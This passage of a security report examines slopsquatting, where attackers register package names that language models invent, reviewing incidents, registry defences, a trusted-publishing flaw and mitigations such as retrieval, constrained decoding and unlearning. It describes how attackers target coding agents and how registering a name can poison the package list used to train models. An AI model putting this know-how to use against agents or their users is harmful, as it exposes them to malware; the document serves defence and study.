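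### A demonstration and an ambiguous attack

The best-known case is a demonstration by Bar Lanyado. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that in early 2024 Lanyado noticed models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. The real tool is an optional part of the huggingface_hub package. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

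Part of that total may come from people who followed a README in one of Alibaba's public repositories. The Chinese technology company had mistakenly copied the invented install command into it, so people could run the command without consulting a model. The download count doesn't separate those readers from people who were following a model's advice, and other people may have guessed the shorter name. The package's downloads do show that an invented name can attract a lot of installs, and that careless copying can spread it further. Later, another invented name, react-codeshift, spread accidentally through skill files before a researcher claimed it.

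The npm package unused-imports was a real attack. OSV's *MAL-2025-48781* (2025), an entry in an open database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes code that ran during installation and stole login tokens for npm, git and automated build systems. The package belonged to a campaign that Koi Security (2025) named PhantomRaven, which had 126 packages and more than 86,000 downloads. The packages looked harmless, but each listed a dependency at a web address the attacker controlled, and npm fetched the malicious code from there.

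It is harder to tell whether unused-imports was also slopsquatting. Koi Security writes that the attacker chose names that models invent, and that victims installed the packages because an AI recommended them. But it reports no test in which a model produced any of the names, and it doesn't explain how it knows that victims were following AI recommendations. Its three examples are all real package names with the prefix missing. The name unused-imports, for example, is missing the prefix of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for the JavaScript code checker ESLint. A model might well drop the prefix, but so might a person. Many other names on the campaign's list resemble those of companies' internal packages, which suggests that the attacker was at least partly trying dependency confusion.

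Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, also treats unused-imports as possible slopsquatting but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". The package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV listed it as malware. Durnas thinks these could come from AI recommendations, other packages that depend on it, or old documentation. The attack is certain, but its connection to model errors, though plausible, is unproven.

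### The August 2026 wave

Over 48 hours in early August 2026, an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, the first detailed account, counted 788. Each package downloaded further malware as soon as a program imported it, so it needed no install script. If models invented the names, this would be by far the largest slopsquatting attack on record.

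The body of the report makes a much weaker claim than its title. It says the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", and it describes no attempt to get a model to produce any of the names. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the sentence, including "appear to". By 8 August, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) stated as fact in its headline that the packages exploited AI hallucinations.

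The package names suggest another explanation. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, traced 993 packages in the campaign and found that they copy the internal package names of the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. Strict matching of name prefixes links 850 of them to the bank. Most of the others are generic banking terms, and only seven suggest a link to anything else. Some names contain the paths of internal services, which are too specific for an outsider to guess. CloudSEK thinks the attacker probably worked from a leaked file, an exposed registry index or an insider's knowledge.

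The malware contains stronger evidence than the names. One of its later stages lists nine internet addresses, three of which belong to T-Bank or a payment company the bank owns. Before contacting the attacker's servers, the program looks up the bank's internal package store and continues only if it gets an answer. OpenSourceMalware had seen the same three addresses but did not say whether they were connectivity checks or decoys. CloudSEK ran the malware three times, and each time the program looked up the bank's package store first. An attacker hoping to catch coding agents at random would have no reason to make the malware depend on a particular bank's network.

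Other analysts' findings fit this account. Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanner, examined two of the packages on 5 August. Its findings, in OSV's *MAL-2026-12276* (2026) and *MAL-2026-12256* (2026), describe imitations of T-Bank's internal names. One calls the package consistent with dependency confusion, and the other describes "a targeted supply-chain intrusion". Both findings were available three days before Loupia's headline. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes how the attacker combined recurring terms into names and doesn't mention AI hallucinations.

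Nobody has published a test of whether models generate these names, so some overlap with slopsquatting remains possible. A model trained on leaked code could in principle repeat a bank's internal package name, as Nesbitt suggested. But the evidence about the attacker's target is strong enough to classify the August wave as dependency confusion and leave it out of any count of slopsquatting. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against the bank.

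A company protects itself against this attack by configuring its installers never to look for private package names on a public registry. A better model wouldn't help, because the requested name is already correct.

### How much a low rate matters

Slopsquatting still seems to be mostly a potential threat. None of these incidents shows that an attacker took a name from a model and then harmed someone who followed the model's advice. Registrations are rare, and most invented names would bring an attacker very few victims. Attackers also have techniques that don't rely on a model's mistakes, as the August campaign demonstrated.

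The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that attackers rarely exploit invented names, because such cases are hard to confirm. Download counts don't show why a machine requested a package. An investigator would need the agent's log from before the install and evidence of how the attacker chose the name. Victims rarely publish these logs, and attackers have no reason to reveal how they chose a name. Some of the malware that registries have removed may have reached people through models without anyone noticing.

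A low rate matters more when agents install packages unattended. Durnas recommends treating such installs as a privileged operation. On the assumptions above, an organisation whose agents write a million answers a year would encounter a registered invented name about 300 times. Most of those packages might be harmless, but a single malicious one could do serious damage.

An attack also costs little, because uploading a package is free and running Churilov's pipeline cost about $1,160 in model usage. Each of the 104 shared names came up about 1.3 times per 10,000 answers on average. If attackers put malware under three typical names, they would add about 4 exposures per 10,000 answers, more than all 25 known registrations produce together.

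On the evidence to November 2026, slopsquatting has caused little confirmed harm, and an organisation that already reviews new dependencies has no reason to treat it as its main supply-chain risk. For an agent that installs packages unattended, however, low exposure depends mostly on attackers not registering the names it invents, and the quickest registration in Churilov's data came only 13 days into the period he tracked.

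## What package registries block, remove and vouch for

An attacker must register an invented package name on PyPI or npm before exploiting it. Both registries refuse some names and remove malware once they know about it, and npm now scans packages before anyone can install them. A new package with an unremarkable name and well-hidden malware can still get through.

### Which names a registry refuses

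PyPI refuses a new project if its name matches an existing one under either of two comparisons. The first, called normalisation, ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. UV Forge's *PyPI Name Checker* gives the example of my_app, my-app and My.App, which all count as one name, so an agent that mixes up these spellings still gets the right package. The second comparison removes the separators and treats some look-alike characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0, as equal.

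Neither comparison catches a missing letter, yet more than half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invent are one character away from a real package. According to PyPI (2025), the registry now flags likely typosquats when someone creates a project, but it does not necessarily refuse the names it flags.

PyPI's administrators also keep a list of prohibited names, which the public can't search. They often add a name after removing malware that used it. In *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a discussion on Python's forum, a developer describes trying to register a name that appeared free, with no way to find out beforehand that it was blocked. The hidden list also makes it harder for outside researchers to estimate how many invented names an attacker could register.

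npm rejects a new unscoped name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. Scopes offer stronger protection, because only a scope's owner can publish in it. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package in the @opentelemetry scope, which already holds 170 packages, but no outsider can publish a package there. If a model invents the scope too, there is no such protection, because an attacker can open an account under the unused scope name.

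In April 2026 Churilov asked PyPI's security team and the scanning company Socket how many of the names on his list an outsider could register. PyPI replied that its prohibited list and normalisation rules left 41 of the Python names registrable, but did not say which. That is 38% of the 109 Python names he first reported, or 34% of the 121 he later found in his data. Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names registrable. Of the other six, four belonged to Ember's scope, one was already a published package, and one was held by npm.

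Churilov has since cut the list to 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. All 12 npm names that Socket considered registrable are still on it. The figure of 41 may not apply to the new list, because some of those names may be among the 33 Python entries he removed.

### Checks at upload

PyPI's automatic checks at upload mostly concern the account and file format. PyPI rejects disposable email addresses and has become stricter about malformed packages. It also refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen credential can't add malware to a long-trusted release. An attacker who registers an invented name can satisfy all these rules with an ordinary email address and a well-formed package.

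npm scans the code itself. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), announced on 28 July, says that a new package becomes installable only after an automatic scan, which typically takes about five minutes. npm may then publish the package, hold it for manual review or block it. Makers of legitimate security tools that resemble malware must declare this in the package, though the declaration doesn't guarantee approval.

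GitHub has published no detection rate for the scan, so it is hard to tell how much malware it stops. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April that npm already scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. OpenSourceMalware doubts that people could keep up with a five-minute schedule and infers that npm now blocks packages automatically. The two accounts are compatible if npm automatically blocks only clear cases and holds doubtful ones for review.

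Running the scanner earlier is an improvement even if the scanner itself is unchanged, because malware it recognises never becomes installable. OpenSourceMalware expects the scanner to miss packages that fetch their malicious code later or activate only under certain conditions. An attacker can also publish a clean first version and add malware weeks later. The later version gets its own scan, but by then the package's history makes it look more ordinary.

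The malware that appeared on npm in early August is only weak evidence against the scanner. In addition to the wave of packages imitating T-Bank's internal names, *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of keyv and two other popular packages on 4 August. The scanner may not yet have been running for every package then, because the July notice gave no start date. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes the scanner as in operation by 3 September.

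### Reports and quarantine

Once a malicious package is public, somebody has to notice it before it can be removed. PyPI accepts reports from any logged-in user and has a separate channel for security researchers who regularly scan new packages. Since August 2024, its administrators have been able to quarantine a project, which stops pip from installing it and the owner from changing it.

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project before they are certain, because they can reverse a quarantine, whereas deleting a project is practically permanent. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that the administrators had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of 2024 and cleared only one. That project contained obfuscated code, which PyPI's rules prohibit, and its owner corrected the problem.

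PyPI later added automatic quarantine, which trusted researchers can trigger by reporting a package, without an administrator. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives timings for two attacks in which malicious releases of established packages stole login credentials. An administrator quarantined litellm, a library for calling language models, and the automatic system quarantined telnyx.

| Interval | litellm | telnyx |
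|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

The automatic response was slower here, perhaps because the system has to wait for enough trusted reports. The design PyPI outlined in 2024 required at least two reports, one of them from a trusted researcher. Although PyPI quarantined the malicious litellm releases within three hours, people had already downloaded them more than 119,000 times. An installer set to wait a few days before accepting new releases would not have chosen either one.

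Those times may be optimistic for a package registered under an invented name. Litellm gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, and 13 users reported its malicious releases. A slopsquatted package might have only a few dozen installs, many of them by agents, so it could stay public for much longer before anyone reports it.

PyPI's broader figures also measure response time from when a report arrives. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, who works with volunteer administrators and outside reporters. New projects averaged about 360 a day in 2025 and had reached 700 to 800 a day by April 2026.

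OpenSourceMalware says that malicious npm packages have stayed public for six minutes to six weeks, and that thousands of reported ones are still available. It offers no data for either claim, and GitHub has not published removal times comparable to PyPI's.

### What is left under a removed name

When PyPI's administrators delete a malicious project, they often prohibit its name too. An agent that later tries to install a package by that name gets an error. This is safe, although the agent may then try another invented name.

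npm usually keeps a removed package's name in use by publishing a security-holding placeholder, a harmless package that npm controls. An agent can install the placeholder without any error and discover only when its program runs that the expected code isn't there. A check that asks only whether a name exists on npm will also accept it.

Placeholders matter because models continue to suggest invented names after npm has removed the malware published under them. Churilov calls names with a malware history natural targets for slopsquatting, but an attacker can't register the 13 npm names that have placeholders. Names that no registry has reserved are a greater concern. He found 15 more npm names whose packages had been unpublished, and two of those packages have malware records.

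Quarantined PyPI projects can confuse automated checks. Jon's *Detecting Quarantined Packages* describes one PyPI interface returning a normal answer for such a project while another returned "not found". Since August 2025, PyPI has published each project's status in machine-readable form (PyPI, 2025), so tools no longer need to infer it from the mismatch.

### How trusted publishing and provenance work

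Rules on names do nothing when an attacker takes over a package that people already use. Both registries try to prevent this with trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived passwords or tokens with a short-lived credential for each release. It works as follows:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow in it. A workflow is a script that an automated build service runs.
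2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, it issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow uploads the release. It can also attach a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository and build that produced the file.

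npm attaches the attestation automatically when the repository and the package are both public. A reader can then check that a release came from the project's usual repository, and an attacker who has stolen an old token can't reproduce that record. Litellm and telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after their attacks, which had begun with an exposed token.

An attestation identifies the repository a package came from, but it does not show that the author is honest. Someone who registers an invented name can create a repository, put malware in it and publish the package with a valid attestation. For a well-known package, a user can compare the repository address in the attestation with the project's official one, but an invented package has no official repository.

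Even an attestation from the right repository doesn't prove that the maintainer approved the release. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes malicious npm releases that carried valid provenance from the projects' own repositories. The attacker had gained write access to those repositories, and npm accepted the resulting builds under its default settings, though a stricter optional setting would have blocked them.

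Partly for such reasons, the OpenJS Foundation considers publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, the safest option for many projects, and particularly recommends it for security-critical libraries with a small team. To address the same problem, GitHub introduced staged publishing in May 2026. It lets a workflow upload a release, but a maintainer must approve the release before anyone can install it. Staged publishing is optional, and it wouldn't stop a malicious author, who would approve the release.

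An agent also can't tell much about a package from a missing attestation, because only 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included one. An agent that refused every release without one would reject a lot of legitimate software.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026 Bloom Security described a way to publish new versions of someone else's npm package without stealing a credential. The company called the flaw SlugFest, after the "slug", the part of a GitHub repository's address that gives its owner and name.

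GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames the repository. The token in step 2 contained this number, but until the repository had published its first release, npm ignored the number and checked only the address. If a maintainer had set up trusted publishing, never used it and then renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old address and receive permission to publish. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers, who compared this to a house whose key passes to whoever moves in after the owner leaves.

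Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026), Bloom tried the complete attack only on a package and repositories its own researchers controlled. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the attack maliciously. A hijacked release would have carried a valid attestation naming the address the maintainer had once used, so a user who compared only addresses could easily have accepted it.

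Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. By Bloom's account, GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six more messages. GitHub announced its fix on 2 October, 118 days after the report. A new trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes a release with it, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity.

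Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it also secured older setups that had already published a release. Myers's account suggests those setups were not exposed, because npm began relying on the permanent number after the first release.

Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. The figures come from Bloom's own customers, and the company sells protection against such risks. Bloom also said it had blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, which shows that agents request these packages but not that this one contained malware.

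### Should registries reserve invented names in advance?

PyPI can already stop attackers from registering invented names by adding the names to its prohibited list, and npm can do the same by publishing placeholders. Neither registry appears to have said publicly whether it would do this for names that have never carried malware. In July, somebody was still able to register at least one name from the list Churilov disclosed in April.

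Volunteers and security companies can't easily protect users by reserving package names themselves. PyPI's name-retention policy treats an empty package that only holds a name as squatting, and administrators may remove it. Someone who reserves a name for protection therefore looks much like someone who hopes to profit from it later.

If the registries did it, they would need a list of names. Researchers can produce one by testing several companies' models, as Churilov did, but the list would need updating as the models change. Researchers also need somewhere to send it. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support portal directed him to an unsuitable bug-bounty programme. The AI companies could test their own models before release, although each would see only its own models' errors.

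Registry logs may be the best source of names to reserve, because they record which nonexistent packages real installers request, and a laboratory test can't show that. The logs would also contain mistyped names and companies' internal package names, but reserving those on a public registry could also prevent some typosquatting and dependency confusion.

Reserving the package names that models invent would place some of the burden on honest publishers, because these names sound plausible and are often ones a developer might reasonably want. Existing rules already cause this kind of problem. In *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of nomad-tools says they could not register nomadtools for the same software because PyPI considered the two names too similar. Legitimate projects would need a way to claim reserved names, and PyPI handled more than 500 requests concerning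 project names in 2025 after clearing a nine-month backlog.

The harm from reserving names depends mostly on how many are reserved. Reserving all 205,474 names that Spracklen and colleagues collected would block many good names, including thousands that a model may never produce again. Churilov's 104 shared names would be a much better start, because models give them far more often than other invented names and some are already unavailable to outsiders. Reserving the rest of the 104 would take little work, and the registries could release a name whenever a real project needed it.

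## Making the model name fewer packages that do not exist

Registries can block only some of the names that models invent, so researchers have also tried to make models invent fewer. Some methods change the prompt or the way the model selects words, and others change the model itself. In tests, several methods more than halved the share of package names that were invented, and one cut it to zero in install commands. But most of these methods treat a package as real if it is on the registry, so they give much less protection once an attacker has registered an invented name.

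Nearly all the tests used open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. None of the tests covered an agent's work on a whole project.

### Giving the model real names

Retrieval can search a database of real packages for ones that suit the request and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues built its database from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. A language model wrote questions that each package could help answer, which produced 65,000 short statements linking a package to a topic. The program added the five most relevant statements to each request.

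This halved the share of invented names for CodeLlama 7B, from 26.28% to 13.40%. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B improved less, from 16.14% to 12.24%.

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences across 32 combinations of eight small models and four languages. Retrieval did best on average, lowering the share of invented package names from 29.7% to 18.1%. They write in the abstract that retrieval helped in 18 of the 32 combinations, but in their detailed results it lowered the rate in 24 and beat every other method in 19.

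The effect of retrieval depended heavily on the programming language. It lowered the average rate by 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust. In JavaScript it raised the average by 12.7 points and made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm database or the search settings but did not identify the fault. Anyone who adds retrieval to an agent should measure the rate before and after in each language.

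*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from retrieval, which it tested on five models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek Coder's rate of naming nonexistent packages fell from 8.39% to 5.77%, but Qwen2.5-Coder's rose slightly, from 3.25% to 3.33%. Answers also took 10% to 70% longer.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that neither retrieval nor self-review effectively reduced invented crates in Rust, although Djire and colleagues had found that retrieval helped most in Rust. The difference may come from the tasks. Djire's models listed packages and could copy real names from the prompt, while Zheng's models wrote programs. Nearly half of the crates Zheng's models invented were real modules that the model had mistaken for packages, and supplying a few real crate names would not necessarily correct that mistake.

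### Asking the model to check its own answer

In self-refinement, the model judges whether each package it has just named is valid. If it rejects any, it generates a new answer without them, usually for up to five rounds. This needs no database, but it works only if the model can detect its own errors.

In the 2024 study, CodeLlama mostly failed to spot invented package names and tended to call every package valid. Its rate of naming nonexistent packages fell only slightly, from 26.28% to 25.51%. DeepSeek Coder was better at spotting invented names, and its rate fell from 16.14% to 13.04%.

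Djire and colleagues found similar differences between models. Self-refinement cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Python from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. The average across all 32 combinations fell from 29.7% to 25.6%.

Li and Gao designed a more structured review called Chain-of-Confirmation. It has three steps:

1. The model extracts the package names and their registries from its own answer.
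2. For each package, it answers yes or no to a separate question about whether that exact name exists in the registry.
3. It writes the code again, using only the packages it has confirmed.

The separate question matters because models tend to be more accurate when checking a fact on its own than when producing it within a longer answer. On 20,721 coding questions, the method lowered GPT-4o-mini's share of invented names from 7.48% to 3.63%. The total number of packages named fell from 1,925 to 1,569, so the model also dropped some real ones.

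One-line warnings reduced the rate of nonexistent packages by less. Telling the model not to recommend packages that can't be found lowered the rate to 6.43%. Telling it to avoid recommending packages at all lowered the rate to 5.68%, but the model then named only 809 packages.

Chain-of-Confirmation is one of the few methods here that users can apply to a commercial model without access to its internals. It takes at least two extra requests per answer, plus the time to write the code twice. The confirmations also rely on the same learned knowledge that produced the invented names, so a model that is confident in an invented name may confirm it.

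### Changing how the model chooses each word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method picks one. Five of the defences that Djire and colleagues tested change only how the token is picked. The table gives the average share of invented names across the 32 combinations. Djire and colleagues report some of these averages, and the rest are calculated from their detailed results.

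| Method | What it does | Invented names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | Picks a token at random, weighted by probability | 29.7 |
| Retrieval | Adds five relevant packages to the prompt | 18.1 |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most probable token | 25.6 |
| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its list up to five times | 25.6 |
| Nudging | Takes tokens from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5 |
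| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that the model rates higher than a weaker model does | 29.8 |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Uses DoLa's comparison only at selected tokens | 33.8 |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late layers | 38.0 |

The contrastive methods are meant to separate what a model has learned from what merely sounds plausible. They were developed for factual questions in ordinary language and did not work well for package names. With DoLa, between 83.5% and 91.2% of the packages named by the smallest DeepSeek model did not exist.

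The average for nudging combines opposite effects. Nudging raised the rate from about 31% to 55% for the two DeepSeek models but lowered it from 29% to 17% for the other six, about as much as retrieval did. Nudging can also damage the code. When DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote Rust programs with nudging, 29% of them had syntax errors.

Greedy decoding is the easiest of these changes to make, because many services let users set the temperature to zero. It will probably help little with commercial models, though, since the OpenAI models in the 2024 study named nonexistent packages about as often at a temperature of 0 as at 1.

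### Why a low rate can mislead

A model can lower its share of invented names by naming fewer packages. A model that never names one has a rate of zero but doesn't help someone who needs a library. In Python, nudging lowered the rate, but the eight models also named far fewer packages, 17,628 compared with 79,965 under ordinary decoding.

To measure this loss, Djire and colleagues introduced a usefulness score, which they call Package Utility. They had written each task from the description of a real package. For each task they built a reference set containing that package and the packages with the most similar descriptions. The score combines two fractions:

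precision = suggested packages in the reference set ÷ all suggested packages

recall = suggested packages in the reference set ÷ all packages in the reference set

usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model suggests four packages and two of them are in a reference set of five, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its usefulness is about 44%. Invented and irrelevant names both lower precision. A very short list lowers recall, and an empty list has a usefulness of zero.

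Greedy decoding lowered the rate of invented names and had the highest usefulness under all five ways of building the reference set. Djire and colleagues therefore consider it the best compromise among the methods they scored on both measures. Retrieval had a much lower rate of invented names, but it does not appear to have been scored for usefulness, so it's unclear whether it made the output less useful.

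The score is better for comparing methods than for judging one model. It averaged 15.5 out of 100 when the reference set held only the original package and 4.3 when it held ten, mainly because the models recovered few of the ten. A suitable package also counts as useless if its description uses different words.

### When the prompt contains a made-up name

Users sometimes ask for a package that does not exist, perhaps because they misremember its name. Djire and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with 1,000 nonexistent names for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript, writing prompts that told the model to install and use each one. They reused these names for Ruby and Rust.

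With ordinary decoding, the average share of invented names rose from 29.7% to about 73%. The abstract describes the increase as up to 45 percentage points, but that is close to the average across the 32 combinations, and Gemma 4B's average across the four languages rose by 58 points.

Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate of invented package names in 29 of the 32 combinations. The best single result was for Gemma 4B in Python, where retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. But with either method, models still invented about 60% of names on average. Methods that only change decoding were unreliable, because a name in the prompt becomes a very likely continuation and nothing in decoding checks whether the package exists.

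### Restricting install commands to a list

PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, also works during decoding, but it makes unlisted names impossible to write in an install command. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the model, a program turns a list of 706,618 PyPI package names into a structure that records which characters can follow each partial name.
2. As the model writes, a parser tracks whether the text is prose, ordinary code or a "pip install" command. It leaves prose and ordinary code alone.
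3. Inside an install command, PackMonitor works out which tokens could continue the partial name towards a name on the list. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The model can end the name only when the complete name is on the list.

If the list held only pillow, pypdf and pdfplumber, a model that had written "pdf" could only go on to spell pdfplumber.

With PackMonitor, all five models had a 0% rate of naming nonexistent packages, compared with 3.25% to 8.39% without it. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Preparing the list took about four seconds, but the program does this once and can then load the result in under a tenth of a second.

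The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems with automatic tests, did not change. This is weak evidence that PackMonitor is harmless, because those problems ask for functions and rarely call for an install command, so the restriction would hardly ever have been active.

The models may also have named the wrong packages despite the 0% rate. A model that starts to write a nonexistent name has to finish with a real one that begins the same way, and that package may have nothing to do with the task. An agent could then install an unrelated package successfully, whereas without the restriction the install would have failed harmlessly if nobody had registered the name. Liu and colleagues checked that the models still named a similar number of packages, but did not measure whether those packages were useful.

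The PackMonitor tests covered only chat answers with "pip install" commands. As tested, the restriction would not apply to package names that an agent writes into a requirements file. PackMonitor also needs direct control over token probabilities, so AI companies and people who run their own models can use it, but customers of a commercial service generally can't.

### Retraining and editing the model

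Fine-tuning means training a model further on selected examples. The 2024 study fine-tuned two models on 560,000 of the answers it had collected, after removing the invented names. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, the largest improvement from any single method in that study, and CodeLlama's fell from 26.28% to 10.27%. Adding retrieval and self-refinement to fine-tuning lowered the rates only slightly more, to 2.40% and 9.32%.

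Fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek Coder's HumanEval score from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few people would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek Coder's in return for fewer invented package names. When the PackMonitor team later tried the fine-tuned models, the models often failed to follow instructions about answer format.

Newer methods try to avoid this damage by changing less of the model's behaviour. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one called BOUND. It first measures which of the model's weight matrices most strongly affect how probable it makes invented names relative to real ones. It then adds small trainable components to the top five and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training makes real names more probable and invented ones less probable, while penalising changes to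 the model's behaviour on related prompts.

The team edited three open models, using just 50 prompts each time. They chose prompts that regularly produced invented package names, so the rate of invented names was already high before editing.

| Task | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6 | 9.0 | 79.9 |
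| Listing packages, new prompts | 44.2 | 15.3 | 65.4 |
| Writing install commands | 33.4 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Writing code | 26.2 | 22.8 | 12.8 |

The improvement was smallest for writing code, which is what coding agents mostly do. The editing took under two minutes on a powerful server, added less than a megabyte of data, and usually changed HumanEval scores by less than two percentage points.

BOUND's comparison with older methods again shows that a low rate of nonexistent packages can be misleading. The editing method ROME reduced Llama 3.1's rate in install commands to zero, but the edited model no longer named any real packages either. Removing BOUND's training signal for real names similarly cut the share of answers with at least one real package from 82% to 15%.

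Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain output. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, created a version called adaptive unlearning, which generates its own training examples. The model answers coding prompts and names the packages it would use, and a program looks up those names in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this total:

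total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other text

The loss on package names falls as the model makes real names more probable and invented names less probable. The loss on all other text keeps the model's general writing and coding from drifting. In an early version without that loss, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process starts again, so that it does not merely memorise the original wording.

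Adaptive unlearning lowered the share of invented package names from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

These are the best results so far for a method that changes the model's weights, but the test was narrow. Training started from 20 tasks, and the 40 test prompts were new wordings of those tasks. The results show that the improvement holds when the tasks are reworded, but not that it extends to different tasks. BOUND had a harder test, with 409 to 934 new prompts for each model.

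### When an attacker has registered the name

All these training methods need an oracle to decide which package names are real, usually a copy of the registry's list. Spracklen and colleagues describe how an attacker can poison the oracle by registering an invented name before the researchers copy the list. Adaptive unlearning would then classify the attacker's package as real and train the model to recommend it more often, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

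Other methods have the same weakness. A retrieval database built from the whole registry could put the attacker's package in the prompt as a suggestion. PackMonitor would allow the name, and its measured hallucination rate would still be 0%.

A list of registered packages protects least against slopsquatting when it is always up to date, because it then includes the names attackers have registered until the registry removes them. Restricting a model to the current list therefore prevents many failed installs but few attacks.

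An older copy of the package list excludes names that attackers registered later, and a model trained with that copy should remain less likely to produce those names even after attackers register them. But an old list also excludes every legitimate package published since. The PackMonitor paper therefore recommends refreshing the list regularly, though each refresh could let in an attacker's new package.

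Chain-of-Confirmation doesn't consult the registry, so an attacker who registers a name doesn't immediately change the model's answer. The answer could change later if the attacker's package appears in a model's training data.

Stricter rules about which packages count as real can reduce the risk. BOUND accepts a package only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, which rules out anything an attacker registers after studying the finished model. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the saved list for malicious registrations before training. The retrieval database in the 2024 study drew only on popular packages, so it is unlikely to include a newly registered one. PackMonitor can work from any list, so a company could limit install commands to packages it has already approved. An attacker who registered an invented name would then also have to get the package through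 the company's review.

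## Checking a package before the agent installs it

Guides to slopsquatting usually advise developers to confirm that a package exists before installing it, but this check can't catch the dangerous packages, because they do exist. An agent can make the check with one request to the registry, and it will catch any invented name that nobody has registered. Those names are harmless because the install would fail anyway.

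### Why existence is a poor test

Suppose an agent needs a library that reads tables from a PDF and chooses tabula. PyPI's *tabula* page shows that the package exists, at version 1.0.5, and describes it as "Ascii table". It formats text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) reports that its last release was on 1 November 2012. The agent needed tabula-py, whose *Getting Started* page gives the correct command, "pip install tabula-py".

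An agent can easily install tabula when it needs tabula-py, because tabula-py is imported as `tabula` and the agent may derive the install command from the import line. The script would then fail when it tried to load the PDF reader. tabula-py's *FAQ* covers this error and tells users to uninstall tabula before installing tabula-py.

Nothing suggests that tabula is malicious, so this mistake only wastes time. But an existence check would give the same result if an attacker owned the name.

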